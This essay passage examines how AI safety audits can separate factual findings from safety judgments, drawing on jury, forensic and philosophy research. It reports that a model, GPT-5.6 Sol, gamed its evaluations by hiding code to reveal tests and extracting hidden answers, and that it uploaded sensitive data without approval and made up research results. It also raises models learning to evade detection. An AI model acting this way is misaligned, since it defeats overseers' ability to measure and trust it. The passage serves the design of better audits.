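None of these audits assigns the factual findings and the safety judgment to different people. METR established the facts about the survey and also decided whether the risk was very low, and the institute's experts weighed the evidence and awarded the grades. The May review is also limited because METR took its five claims from Anthropic's own argument, so a danger that Anthropic hadn't mentioned could enter the review only as an objection, as partial automation did. METR's current approach should help with this, because METR now proposes to investigate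 three subjects of its own choosing at each developer: whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment, whether internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the company's progress.

These audits also had no rule for what happens when the evidence falls short. In a civil trial, the side that makes a claim normally has to prove it and loses if its evidence isn't good enough. Anthropic claimed that the risk was very low, and METR found that the evidence in the report didn't establish this. METR then supplied the missing evidence itself, partly from the months in which the public had already been using the model.

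## Whether evaluators keep findings apart from their overall view

When the same team establishes the facts and judges the danger, as METR did, its view of the danger could affect its factual findings, and readers of its report might not know. This does not seem to have been tested on AI auditors, but researchers have tested jurors, judges and forensic examiners, and more recently AI models that grade other models' work.

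### Jurors with two kinds of form

Lawyers have argued about verdict forms for centuries, but Sood, in *What's So Special About General Verdicts?* (2021), found only two published empirical studies of them. The article is a proposal for more research.

In one of the two studies, Wiggins and Breckler (1990) showed mock jurors a video of a defamation trial with fairly balanced evidence. Half gave a general verdict and half answered factual questions on a special verdict form. The two groups favoured the plaintiff about equally often. The special verdict group understood better who had to prove what, but was less confident. According to Greene and Bornstein's (2000) review of research on jury damages, that group also awarded more compensation. In both groups, jurors tended to side with the party they liked and whose case had impressed them. Wiggins and Breckler concluded that people went by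 their overall impression whichever form they had. If so, the form alone won't keep findings separate from the overall view.

The other study, Heuer and Penrod's *Trial Complexity* (1994), surveyed judges and jurors after 160 real trials. Jurors who got verdict forms felt better informed and more satisfied that they had reached the right verdict. The researchers randomly varied whether jurors could take notes and ask questions, but not whether they got a form, so judges who used forms may have differed from those who didn't in other ways. Jurors may also have been satisfied with a wrong verdict.

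Much better evidence arrived in December 2025. Burd, Hans and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Decisions?*, reused the defamation case. A man had implied that his maid stole some jewellery, which later turned up in his house, and she said his bad reference had stopped her finding work. In the first experiment, 267 people read a summary of the trial. Some gave a general verdict, some gave a general verdict with written reasons before or after it, and 71 answered four questions instead:

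| Question | Answer the maid needed | Share who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Did he make a defamatory statement about her? | Yes | 68% |
| Did it injure her? | Yes | 68% |
| Did he act with malice or reckless disregard? | Yes | 49% |
| Did he prove that the statement was true? | No | 83% |

The maid needed all four answers to win, so she won with at most 49% of these jurors. The published totals imply that she won with at least 70% of the people who used the other forms.

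People rated the strength of each side's case about the same whichever form they had. If those with the special form had picked a winner and then filled in answers to match, the maid should have won about as often as she did under the other forms. Apparently some of them answered the questions without aiming for a particular winner, or aimed for one but didn't know which answers would produce it. Burd and colleagues suspect that jurors didn't realise how their answers would affect the outcome. But the form listed which combination of answers led to damages, so an attentive juror could have worked it out.

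In the second experiment, people listened to a longer version of the trial and deliberated over Zoom. The special form now also asked for reasons. After exclusions there were 220 jurors in 49 juries:

| Result | General verdict | Special verdict with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| For the maid | 5 juries | 2 juries |
| For her employer | 9 | 25 |
| No verdict | 8 | Not possible |

*Diverging Decisions?* reports this as 93% of juries finding for the employer with the special form, against 41% with the general one. That exaggerates the effect, because only the general-verdict juries had to be unanimous, and they had 30 minutes to do so. Among juries that reached a verdict, the maid won 5 of 14 with the general form and 2 of 27 with the special one. This difference only just passes the usual test of significance, and the confidence interval includes no effect. Jurors who used the special form were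 also more confident in their verdict, the opposite of what Wiggins and Breckler found.

Two other sets of experiments had similar results. In a product liability case that Greene and Bornstein describe, Schmidt and Diamond (1998) found that mock jurors with a general form were nearly twice as likely to favour the plaintiff. Burd and colleagues report that in Sood's later experiments on criminal cases, jurors who answered questions before giving an overall verdict acquitted more often, though they understood the law no better. The judges in *Spock* had feared the opposite effect, that a sequence of questions would push jurors towards guilt.

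Prosecutors may have anticipated this result. Sood (2023) surveyed more than 1,600 lawyers, judges and members of the public for *Reaching a Verdict*, and prosecutors were the most opposed to adding written questions to criminal trials.

Separate questions didn't remove prejudice, however. In Sood's experiment on a mercy killing, the verdict form affected how often jurors convicted Christian defendants, Black or white, of a lesser crime, but not how often they convicted a Muslim defendant of one.

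On this evidence, a list of questions probably hurts whichever side has to prove all of them. A longer list would therefore make an audit harder for an AI developer to pass if the developer has to establish every favourable finding, and easier if a critic has to establish every step leading to a disaster. Whoever designs the audit should choose deliberately which side has to prove the findings. The experiments can't show which form is more accurate, because the researchers used ambiguous cases with no known right answer.

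### When the conclusion changes the facts

Wiggins and Breckler's jurors may have shown what psychologists call a coherence shift. Once someone weighing a complicated case starts to lean one way, their view of the separate facts shifts to fit.

Holyoak and Simon (1999) asked participants for their opinions on several points out of context, such as whether an internet message board is more like a newspaper or a telephone. Later, the participants acted as judges in a libel suit brought by a company against an investor who had criticised it on a message board. By the time they decided the case, their opinions on the separate points had moved towards the side they favoured, even though the points had little to do with one another. The shift had begun before they committed to a verdict. Simon, Snow and Read (2004) found the same pattern in a theft case, and showed that changing one piece of evidence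 could alter people's ratings of unrelated evidence.

Warnings don't seem to help much. Burd and colleagues describe an experiment by Carlson and Russo (2001) in which mock jurors distorted new evidence to favour the verdict they already preferred, despite instructions not to. The more confident they were, the more they distorted it. Other experiments have found that ambiguous information is the easiest to distort.

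An auditor's existing opinion of an agent is likely to affect findings that depend on interpretation, such as those from reading transcripts, much more than findings from matching log entries. The readers in the insurer's audit found 6 concealed failures among 300 transcripts. Suppose 4 were clear and the other 2 came from a group of 8 borderline cases. A reader who distrusted the agent might have counted all 8, for a total of 12 failures (4%), while a reader who liked it might have counted none of them, for a total of 4 (1.3%). If the limit were 3%, the agent would fail with the first reader and pass with the second, and both readers would feel that they had followed the definition.

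The same auditor may then lean the same way on several other ambiguous questions. Six findings that all agree may therefore be fewer than six independent pieces of evidence, because some of them may reflect a single opinion.

Asking for reasons might help if people write them before deciding. In a study of Chinese judges cited by Burd and colleagues, Liu (2018) found that writing reasons before a decision reduced the effect of emotion on it, but writing them afterwards did not. But in the maid's case, Burd and colleagues found that the timing of the reasons made no significant difference. They think this may be because the case aroused little emotion.

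### Telling fact-finders what their answers do

American courts disagree about whether jurors should know the legal effect of their answers. Suppose the cyclist from the collision at the junction was also careless, and the jury has to divide the fault. In many states, a plaintiff who is more than half at fault gets nothing. A juror who puts the cyclist's share of the fault at 55% may believe the cyclist will still collect 45% of the damages.

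Some courts want the judge to explain the rule so that jurors don't guess at it, while others want the judge not to mention it, in case jurors choose 49% out of sympathy. Wiggins and Breckler thought special verdicts were more likely to favour one side by accident when jurors didn't know the consequences.

Both worries have some support. In a study that Greene and Bornstein cite, 20% of jurors said they had allowed for the plaintiff's legal fees when setting damages, and 12% mentioned taxes. Courts often give jurors no instruction on either. To test the other worry, Diamond and Casper (1992) used an antitrust case in which the judge automatically triples whatever the jury awards. Jurors were supposed to state only how much the plaintiff had lost. Those who knew about the tripling gave lower figures, so knowing the consequence had changed the finding. But jurors who heard why the law triples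 damages gave higher figures than those who heard only about the tripling.

An experiment by Bornstein (1998) may matter most for audits. Mock jurors were more likely to hold a defendant liable when the plaintiff's injuries were severe, even though severity was not evidence of who caused them. The effect essentially disappeared when the jurors could not award damages, so they seem to have adjusted their liability findings to get the outcome they wanted.

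This is a good reason to have different people make the findings and the safety judgment, and to keep thresholds secret from the auditor where possible. Someone counting log entries may guess that the threshold is 90%, but if it is actually 95%, that guess gives them no reason to push 91% up to 95%. If the threshold has to be public, the auditor should at least know the reasons for it. The tripling experiment suggests this might reduce the temptation to adjust the findings, though one study about antitrust damages is limited evidence.

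### Holding evidence back

Courts can also split a trial so that the jury decides whether the defendant is liable before it hears how badly the plaintiff was hurt.

Zeisel and Callahan (1963) compared split and ordinary injury trials in federal courts in northern Illinois. Defendants won 79% of the split trials and 42% of the ordinary ones. These were real cases, so the split ones may have been different to begin with. But Horowitz and Bordens (1990) got a similar result from mock juries that all received the same evidence about toxic pollution. Most juries in ordinary trials found for the plaintiffs, and most in split trials found for the defendant.

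So splitting seems to keep evidence about injuries out of the decision on liability. But in Horowitz and Bordens's experiment, the juries in split trials that found for the plaintiffs awarded more money on average. Later experiments split off the question of punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, and found larger punitive awards in split trials. Greene and Bornstein describe several possible explanations, including that evidence about the defendant's bad behaviour is fresher in jurors' minds when they hear it just before deciding.

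Whoever makes the safety judgment in an audit could have the same problem. If they learn about a frightening incident on the morning they decide, it may outweigh findings they read a month earlier.

Forensic scientists have a more precise version of the split trial, called sequential unmasking, which Krane and colleagues proposed in 2008. A DNA analyst interprets the crime scene sample and writes down what it shows before seeing the suspect's profile. The analyst may still revise that interpretation afterward, but the original stays on file.

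Dror and Hampikian (2011) showed why a laboratory might want to keep case details from its analysts. In a real rape case, analysts who knew that one suspect had accused another concluded that the accused man could have contributed to a DNA mixture. The researchers gave the same data, without those details, to 17 other analysts. Twelve excluded him, four found the data inconclusive, and one agreed with the original result.

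That is stronger evidence that the problem exists than that sequential unmasking solves it. Studies that compare a working laboratory's error rates before and after it adopts the procedure are hard to find. The 17 analysts also disagreed with one another even though they knew nothing about the case, so hiding the context doesn't remove every source of error.

### Adding up separate ratings

Even if the findings are separate, somebody still has to combine them, and there is a large body of research on whether to do this by a rule or by overall impression.

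In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions about people with predictions from simple formulas. In nearly all of them, the formulas did at least as well as the clinicians. Grove and colleagues (2000) later collected 136 such comparisons from medicine and psychology. The formulas were clearly more accurate in 63, the experts were clearly more accurate in 8, and the rest were roughly tied.

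Kuncel and colleagues (2013) studied hiring and university admissions. When employers combined test scores and interview ratings by formula, the result had a correlation of 0.44 with later job performance, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 would be useless. When experts formed an overall impression from the same sort of information, the correlation was 0.28, and some of those experts knew the jobs and organisations well.

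This is fairly strong support for using a threshold or a scoring rule instead of discretion, but it comes from situations in which people could check predictions against thousands of later outcomes. Nobody has a comparable record of which audited AI agents went on to cause a disaster, so somebody would have to make up the weights in a formula for catastrophic risk. The formula's main advantage would be applying the same weights to every audit.

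In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes changing how the Israeli army interviewed recruits while he served in it in the 1950s. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit, which predicted almost nothing. Kahneman made them rate six traits one at a time, using factual questions about the recruit's past, and finish each rating before starting the next. The sum of the six ratings predicted performance much better. The interviewers hated this method, so he also let them close their eyes at the end and give an overall rating. Once they had done the separate ratings, this intuitive rating predicted performance about as well as the sum.

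Splitting a judgment doesn't always help. Greene and Bornstein describe an experiment by Zickafoose and Bornstein (1999) on how mock jurors set damages. Some set amounts for lost income, pain and other items and then added them up, while others chose a total and then divided it. The totals were the same. Pennington and Hastie (1992) found that mock jurors followed the weight of the evidence less well when it was sorted by legal issue than when it was presented as a story. An audit split into six questions is also sorted by issue, so someone should also read the whole account of what the agent did in March, in chronological order.

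### AI models as graders

An auditor with 300 or 300,000 transcripts will probably have an AI model read them. The obvious approach is to ask the model for one overall score. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with several ways of dividing the task, using AI-written answers to legal questions.

Yu and colleagues developed a method for grading an AI's answers against model answers that lawyers had already written. The grader turned the essential points of each model answer into a checklist and marked whether the AI's answer covered each one. Separately, it broke the AI's answer into claims and checked whether the model answer supported them. Four legal experts did the same kind of marking by hand on 100 answers.

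| How the AI model graded | Correlation with the experts |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.35 |
| Separate scores on general criteria (two methods) | 0.42 and 0.48 |
| Claim by claim, treating all claims alike | 0.38 |
| Checklist written for each question | 0.78 |

Dividing the task helped only slightly until the criteria were specific to the question. The checklists needed fairly little correction. Experts reviewed all 979 criteria, changed about 12% of them, removed less than 1% and added 2%.

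The 0.78 probably makes the checklist method look better than it is, though. The experts also marked each answer in parts, which put the overall score at a disadvantage. Only one expert marked each answer, so nobody knows how well the experts would have agreed with each other.

The separate marks did reveal a gap between coverage and support that the overall score hid. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got the top overall score on 71% of its answers. Its typical answer covered nearly every essential point, but the reference answer supported only about 42% of its claims. Some of the other claims may have been correct, since a legal question can have several valid citations. A lawyer would still want to know about the unsupported claims before filing anything in court.

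*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, by Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), used a harder benchmark, comparing its grader's scores with lawyers' ordinary overall marks from one to five. The grader also split answers, here about contracts, into separate points, labelled each as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and added any important point that was missing. On relevance, its scores had a correlation of about 0.35 to 0.37 with the lawyers' marks. The correlations for two graders that didn't use this method were close to zero.

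On a public set of 170 answers, however, the split grader put only 35% in the same bracket as the lawyers did, against 45% and 41% for the other two graders. Enguehard and colleagues explain that the other graders gave nearly every answer full marks, which about half deserved. The split grader was better at telling good answers from worse ones but less good at giving the exact mark. That may be enough for an auditor who wants to rank five agents, but one who has to say whether an agent is above a threshold should first check the grader's marks against human ones.

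Neither set of correlations shows whether an AI grader judges each criterion independently. Enguehard and colleagues had the model split the answer and label every point in a single prompt, so an early "incorrect" could have influenced later labels. Stureborg and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect when a language model scored several qualities of a text in one response: its later scores shifted towards its earlier ones. Current models are far more capable but might still do this, as expert humans do.

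AI graders have one advantage over jurors, which is that an auditor can ask each question in a new conversation, where the model can't see its other answers. The auditor can also ask the questions again in a different order, or repeat one after a remark that the agent is known to be dangerous, and see whether the answers change. Doing this with human readers would require a new reader each time.

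### Running the insurer's audit again

If the insurer repeated its audit with all this in mind, the log count could stay much as it was, because there is little room for opinion in it. The concealed failures need more care. The following rules all have some evidence behind them, although nobody seems to have tested them together:

- The two people who read the transcripts do nothing else in the audit. They don't know the agent's success rate, what the other reader decided, or the insurer's limit.
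- Each reader records an answer for every transcript, with a short reason written first. The answers are final before anybody discusses whether the agent is safe. A reader can correct a mistake later, but the first answer stays on file.
- Any AI grader works from criteria written for this agent, with one question per conversation.
- The insurer applies its thresholds to the finished answers. Only then does someone who has read everything, including the full story of the pilot, give an overall opinion. If that opinion departs from the thresholds, they say why.

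Dividing the work this way costs more than letting one team do everything, and a small team may not have enough people. It would also be a poor way to explore an unfamiliar model, since an investigator who finds something odd in a transcript needs to be free to look at the logs. The insurer could let investigators explore freely at first, then bring in new readers for the final count.

The insurer could also measure how much the readers' opinion of the agent affects their answers. It would give half of them a note beforehand saying that the agent had done badly in another company's trial, then have everyone read the same 300 transcripts. If the readers with the note counted 10 concealed failures on average and the others counted 6, the insurer would know that a bad reputation alone can raise the agent's reported rate of concealed failures from 2% to over 3%, which is past the limit.

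## Whether findings can be free of judgment in principle

Withholding the threshold from readers can reduce the effect of their opinions on the findings, but it can't help if, as several philosophers have argued, every finding contains some judgment about what matters.

A result from June 2026 shows the difficulty. METR measures AI models by their 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. (The length is how long the task takes a person, not the model.) When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

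| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. Discarding the attempts, for example, left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

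The model's actions in each run are a matter of fact that anyone with the transcripts can look up. Whether they count as cheating depends on the definition, and METR's covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows. Deciding whether a particular run fits that definition takes some judgment.

The choice of row depends on what the reader wants to know. A company that wants honest work should count a cheated task as a failure. No row suits a reader who wants to know whether the model could have done the tasks honestly. The model might have managed some of them without the shortcut, so the first row probably understates its ability, and the third almost certainly overstates it. Any cheating that METR failed to detect inflates all three.

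A special verdict could report all three time horizons, with the definition and the flagged transcripts attached. If a question about the model's time horizon did not specify how to treat cheating, the auditor would answer "not established". METR's post already comes close to this. It also gives METR's judgment that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgment relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so a reader can reject all three time horizons without having a reason to reject the judgment.

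### How much error to tolerate

The best-known argument that findings can't be free of values is in the philosopher Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner started from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be more certain that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

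Philosophers call the chance of recording a wrong finding inductive risk. Suppose the insurer's auditor thinks there is a probability *p* that the tested agent matches the one in the pilot. Wrongly recording "same" would do harm *a*, and wrongly recording "different" would do harm *b*. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *a* from recording "same" and *p* × *b* from recording "different", so "same" is the better answer only if *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If both mistakes are equally bad, the auditor needs to be more than 50% sure to record "same". If a wrong "same" is 19 times as bad, the auditor needs to be more than 95% sure. The evidence determines *p* but not *a* or *b*. Allowing the answer "not established" creates two thresholds instead of one, and both still depend on the stakes.

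AI developers already build judgments into their tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes setting a safety buffer, measured in computing power or months, and choosing a test result that would indicate a model is still that far from a dangerous capability. A finding that a model is below the warning level therefore includes somebody's view of how much margin is enough. An auditor can avoid adopting that view by reporting the score instead.

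### The same slides, read three times

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that inductive risk arises long before anyone accepts a hypothesis. Her main example is a study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who fed dioxin, a toxic pollutant, to rats for two years. Three sets of pathologists examined the same slides of the female rats' livers and counted the animals with tumours:

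| Daily dose, in nanograms per kilogram | 1978, original study | 1980, for the US Environmental Protection Agency | 1990, for the paper industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

By 1990 pathologists had a new written system that was supposed to make it clearer how to classify growths in rat livers. The seven experts who used it still disagreed, so they settled the classifications by majority vote.

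A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will tend to understate the danger, and weaker regulation may then hurt people. Calling them all cancers may lead to expensive regulation that nobody needs. Douglas thinks pathologists should weigh these consequences when they classify the slides. Hiding the doses from them wouldn't have fully blinded them, because the two higher doses also caused liver damage visible under the microscope.

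She thinks values can help decide how much evidence is enough, but wanting a result to be true is never evidence for it. She also accepts that the stakes hardly matter when there is almost no doubt about the answer, or when a mistake would have no effect outside the research. The insurer's log count is close to the first case, while the count of concealed failures is much more like the liver slides.

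### Reporting probabilities instead

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected Rudner's premise in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), arguing that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a scientist tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no live virus. That might be enough evidence to give the vaccine to a pet monkey but not to a child. If the scientist announces that the batch is safe, a doctor may give it to a child too readily, but if the scientist rejects it, a vet loses a usable vaccine. According to Jeffrey, the scientist should instead tell both of them the probability that the batch is free of live virus and let each decide.

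This is another reason to record the auditor's confidence in each finding, since a hospital and a video game studio could then apply different thresholds to the same figure.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is 95% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 95%, so the same problem arises again. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either. But he considered the objection one of the most serious to his view and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

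For an audit, Rudner's point is less serious than it sounds. Reporting 95% when the right figure is 93% usually does much less harm than reporting "yes" when the right answer is "no". The auditor can also give a range.

Douglas's example of the liver slides is a bigger problem for Jeffrey, because someone has to classify the data before anyone can calculate a probability. A regulator who hears that 36% of the rats on the highest dose had tumours can't tell how many of those cases were borderline. Douglas concludes that the scientists have to consider the consequences of these choices, because nobody else has the opportunity to do so.

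An auditor can partly solve this by reporting borderline cases separately. For the insurer's transcripts, the auditor could report "between 4 and 12" concealed failures and attach the eight borderline ones. Someone still has to decide what counts as borderline, but the insurer can now make most of the important choice itself. If there were eight thousand borderline transcripts, nobody would read them all, and the insurer would probably rely on the auditor's classification.

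More recent philosophers have defended Rudner's conclusion on practical grounds. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), accepts that critics rightly faulted Rudner's original argument, but revives it by considering the form in which advisers must report their results. An auditor who must choose between "low", "medium" and "high" confidence can't just pass on a probability. Hicks, Magnus and Wright, in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (2019), argue that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. For example, an auditor with two weeks can test more tasks or test each one more thoroughly, and no formula can determine which kind of mistake is worse.

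An auditor can at least avoid deciding who has the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a disagreement on this. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model is dangerous, and so wants tests that would persuade them beyond doubt. Miotti and Wasil think developers should have to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies do in other high-risk industries. Both sides can accept an auditor's answer of "not established" to a question about a dangerous capability, though the first approach would then let the model go ahead and the second would hold it back.

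### Law and fact as labels

Some legal scholars doubt that there is a natural division between law and fact for the special verdict to follow. In *The Myth of the Law-Fact Distinction*, first published in 2003, Pardo and Allen (2017) argue that law and fact aren't different sorts of things, that people don't come to know them in fundamentally different ways, and that analysing the two concepts won't separate them. In their view, calling a question "law" or "fact" is a way of deciding who should answer it. They think the label depends on the relationship between judge and jury, the conventional meanings of the words, and whether the matter is of general importance or specific to one case.

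An example in Proctor's *Law and Fact in Administration* (2026) makes this easier to believe. The US tax authority's guidance describes an imaginary saleswoman, Donna, who works set hours in Bob's car showroom and reports to his sales manager, and concludes that she is Bob's employee. In the guidance, this is a statement of law. If a real Donna with the same job took Bob to court, the same words would state the conclusion in her case. Courts have treated whether someone is an employee as a legal, factual or mixed question, depending on the context.

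Sevelin (2019), in *What about the non-legal facts*, objects that this account adds little to our understanding, and prefers to distinguish legal facts from non-legal ones. *Questions of Fact in the Practice of Law*, a reply to Allen and Pardo, argues that in practice a question of fact is one that requires inferences from evidence about the events in dispute. By that test, whether the agent hid a failure in transcript 114 is a question of fact, but how many hidden failures the insurer should tolerate isn't.

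Even if Allen and Pardo are right, most of the special verdict would still work, because it needs a division of labour and people can divide labour by convention. The boundary between two postal districts, for example, is a convention that still works for delivering letters.

But an auditor could no longer justify answering a question just by calling it a question of fact. The people who commission the audit would have to choose a boundary and give a reason for it. They shouldn't just copy the courts' boundary. Proctor describes a traditional approach in which "law" covers only what the lawmaker laid down, and whoever finds the facts also makes any further judgment needed to apply it. If a standard required "adequate" logging without defining the term, that approach would leave the auditor to decide what is adequate, which would put the safety judgment back among the findings.

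Wherever the boundary between findings and judgment is drawn, people will have a reason to abuse it. Shahshahani's *The Fact-Law Distinction* presents a formal model of how appeal courts defer to trial courts on questions of fact. In the model, trial courts use their findings to get the outcome they prefer, and they don't always report the facts truthfully. An auditor whose findings nobody could challenge would face the same temptation. It is safer to attach evidence to each finding and not require anyone to defer to the finding.

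### Words that describe and condemn

Words such as "cheating" and "deceptive" both describe behaviour and condemn it. Philosophers call them thick terms, and disagree about whether anyone can separate the description from the condemnation. Auditors usually deal with this by replacing the word with a written definition of the behaviour.

METR's definition of cheating separates findings from judgment fairly well. It refers to rules, since it covers strategies that the task disallows, but a reader can check whether a task had a rule and whether the model broke it. A chess player who thinks the rule on castling is silly can still agree that a move broke it. The definition is less clear where it contrasts cheating with solving the task within the test's "expected" constraints. If nobody told the model not to look for hidden source code, two readers might disagree about whether the expected constraints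 ruled that out.

OpenAI's standard for misaligned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol depends even more on judgment. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that OpenAI counted actions that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". OpenAI found such actions in about 1 in 400 coding tasks taken from its own employees. Examples included uploading sensitive data to services without approval and making up research results. Deciding what a "reasonable" user would object to takes the same sort of judgment as applying the word in negligence law, and readers with low and high opinions of the model might imagine rather different users.

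An auditor could replace this standard with a list of actions, such as sending data to any service that isn't on the approved list. A list would be easier to check but would miss any bad behaviour nobody had thought of. Or the auditor could show each questionable action to twenty of the insurer's programmers and report how many objected. If fourteen objected, that count would be a finding whether or not the programmers were reasonable.

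"Deceptive" is harder to replace. Suppose the auditor defines a message as deceptive if the agent writes that a check passed after receiving output that showed it failing. This would include messages from an agent that had honestly misread the output, but leave out a message saying "every check I relied on passed" from an agent that had ignored the one that failed. The auditor could add a clause about misleading omissions, but then the readers would have to decide what is misleading.

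Some philosophers think this will always happen, because someone who doesn't share the attitude behind a word can't reliably predict how people will apply it to new cases. They may be right about "deceptive" in general. Bertea (2022) takes the milder view that facts and norms are entangled but distinct, in *Where Objective Facts and Norms Meet (and What this Means for Law)*. That distinction is enough for an audit, as long as the report gives the narrow definition, uses a plain name such as "false pass reports", and separately lists the cases that readers thought deceptive but the definition missed.

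The plain name also matters because people disagree about whether a given behaviour is bad news. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported so much of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, because this suggested OpenAI would notice something worse. METR also said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A customer would probably prefer the model that misbehaved less, but could use the same count of misbehaviour as METR.

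### Choosing what to ask

Choosing the questions is partly a judgment about safety. METR focused on GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities rather than its alignment because it thought capability was the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models. An auditor who disagreed would have run different tests.

Rudner knew of a similar argument, that science involves value judgments because scientists choose which problems to study, but he thought it was too weak to prove his conclusion. Other philosophers had replied that this choice comes before the scientific work and is not part of it. Douglas also distinguishes the choice of problem from inductive risk, and notes that people widely accept a role for values in that choice.

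That reply is less reassuring for audits than for science. A scientist who thinks a colleague has chosen the wrong problem can study another one, but an outsider usually can't get into an AI company to run a test that the auditor left out. Letting other people add questions and marking the missing ones as "not asked" helps, but it doesn't make the list of questions neutral.

A special verdict can't be neutral as a whole. But someone who thinks METR should have tested alignment more can still check the 11.3-hour figure, because the reason for asking a question doesn't have to affect its answer.

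### Two kinds of separation

People who want to separate findings from judgment may want findings that are free of all values, so that nobody's view of the stakes influenced them. Or they may want findings that people with different safety judgments can check and agree on.

Rudner and Douglas give good reasons to think many important findings can't meet the first demand. Regulators traditionally divide their work much as a special verdict does. Experts estimate a risk before anyone negotiates over whether to reduce it. *The Use of Science in Policy-Making* (1998), Douglas's dissertation, argues that even the experts' part isn't free of values.

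The second demand is easier to meet. The insurer might insist on 95% confidence in the version match only because a mistake would be expensive. That is a value judgment, but a manager who would have settled for 80% can still check whether the evidence reaches 95%. Removing values also doesn't guarantee agreement, as the 17 DNA analysts showed.

Three readings of the liver slides gave different counts of rats with tumours on the highest dose, ranging from 18 to 34, so that count fails this test. But all three showed significantly more tumours on the two higher doses than in the untreated rats, and no significant difference on the lowest dose. That comparison passes the test. A regulator and a paper manufacturer could both accept it, but they would still disagree about whether the lowest dose was safe, because a study with 50 rats per dose can't detect an extra cancer in one rat out of a hundred.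 According to Douglas, countries that assumed dioxin has a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) similarly argues that tests in which people try to make a model misbehave are informative, and that the useful question is which propositions they establish. In a special verdict, those should be propositions that a different reader of the same results would also accept.

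The insurer could test how much a definition depends on the reader's judgment. The manager who wants the agent and the colleague who distrusts it would each choose a reader, and both readers would apply the same definition to the same 50 transcripts. If they agreed on 48, the definition could be used on the rest, and the report could print the other two in full. If they agreed on only 35, the question-writer would need to rewrite the definition. If rewriting didn't help, the question would belong in the safety judgment, so that nobody would mistake the answer for a finding.
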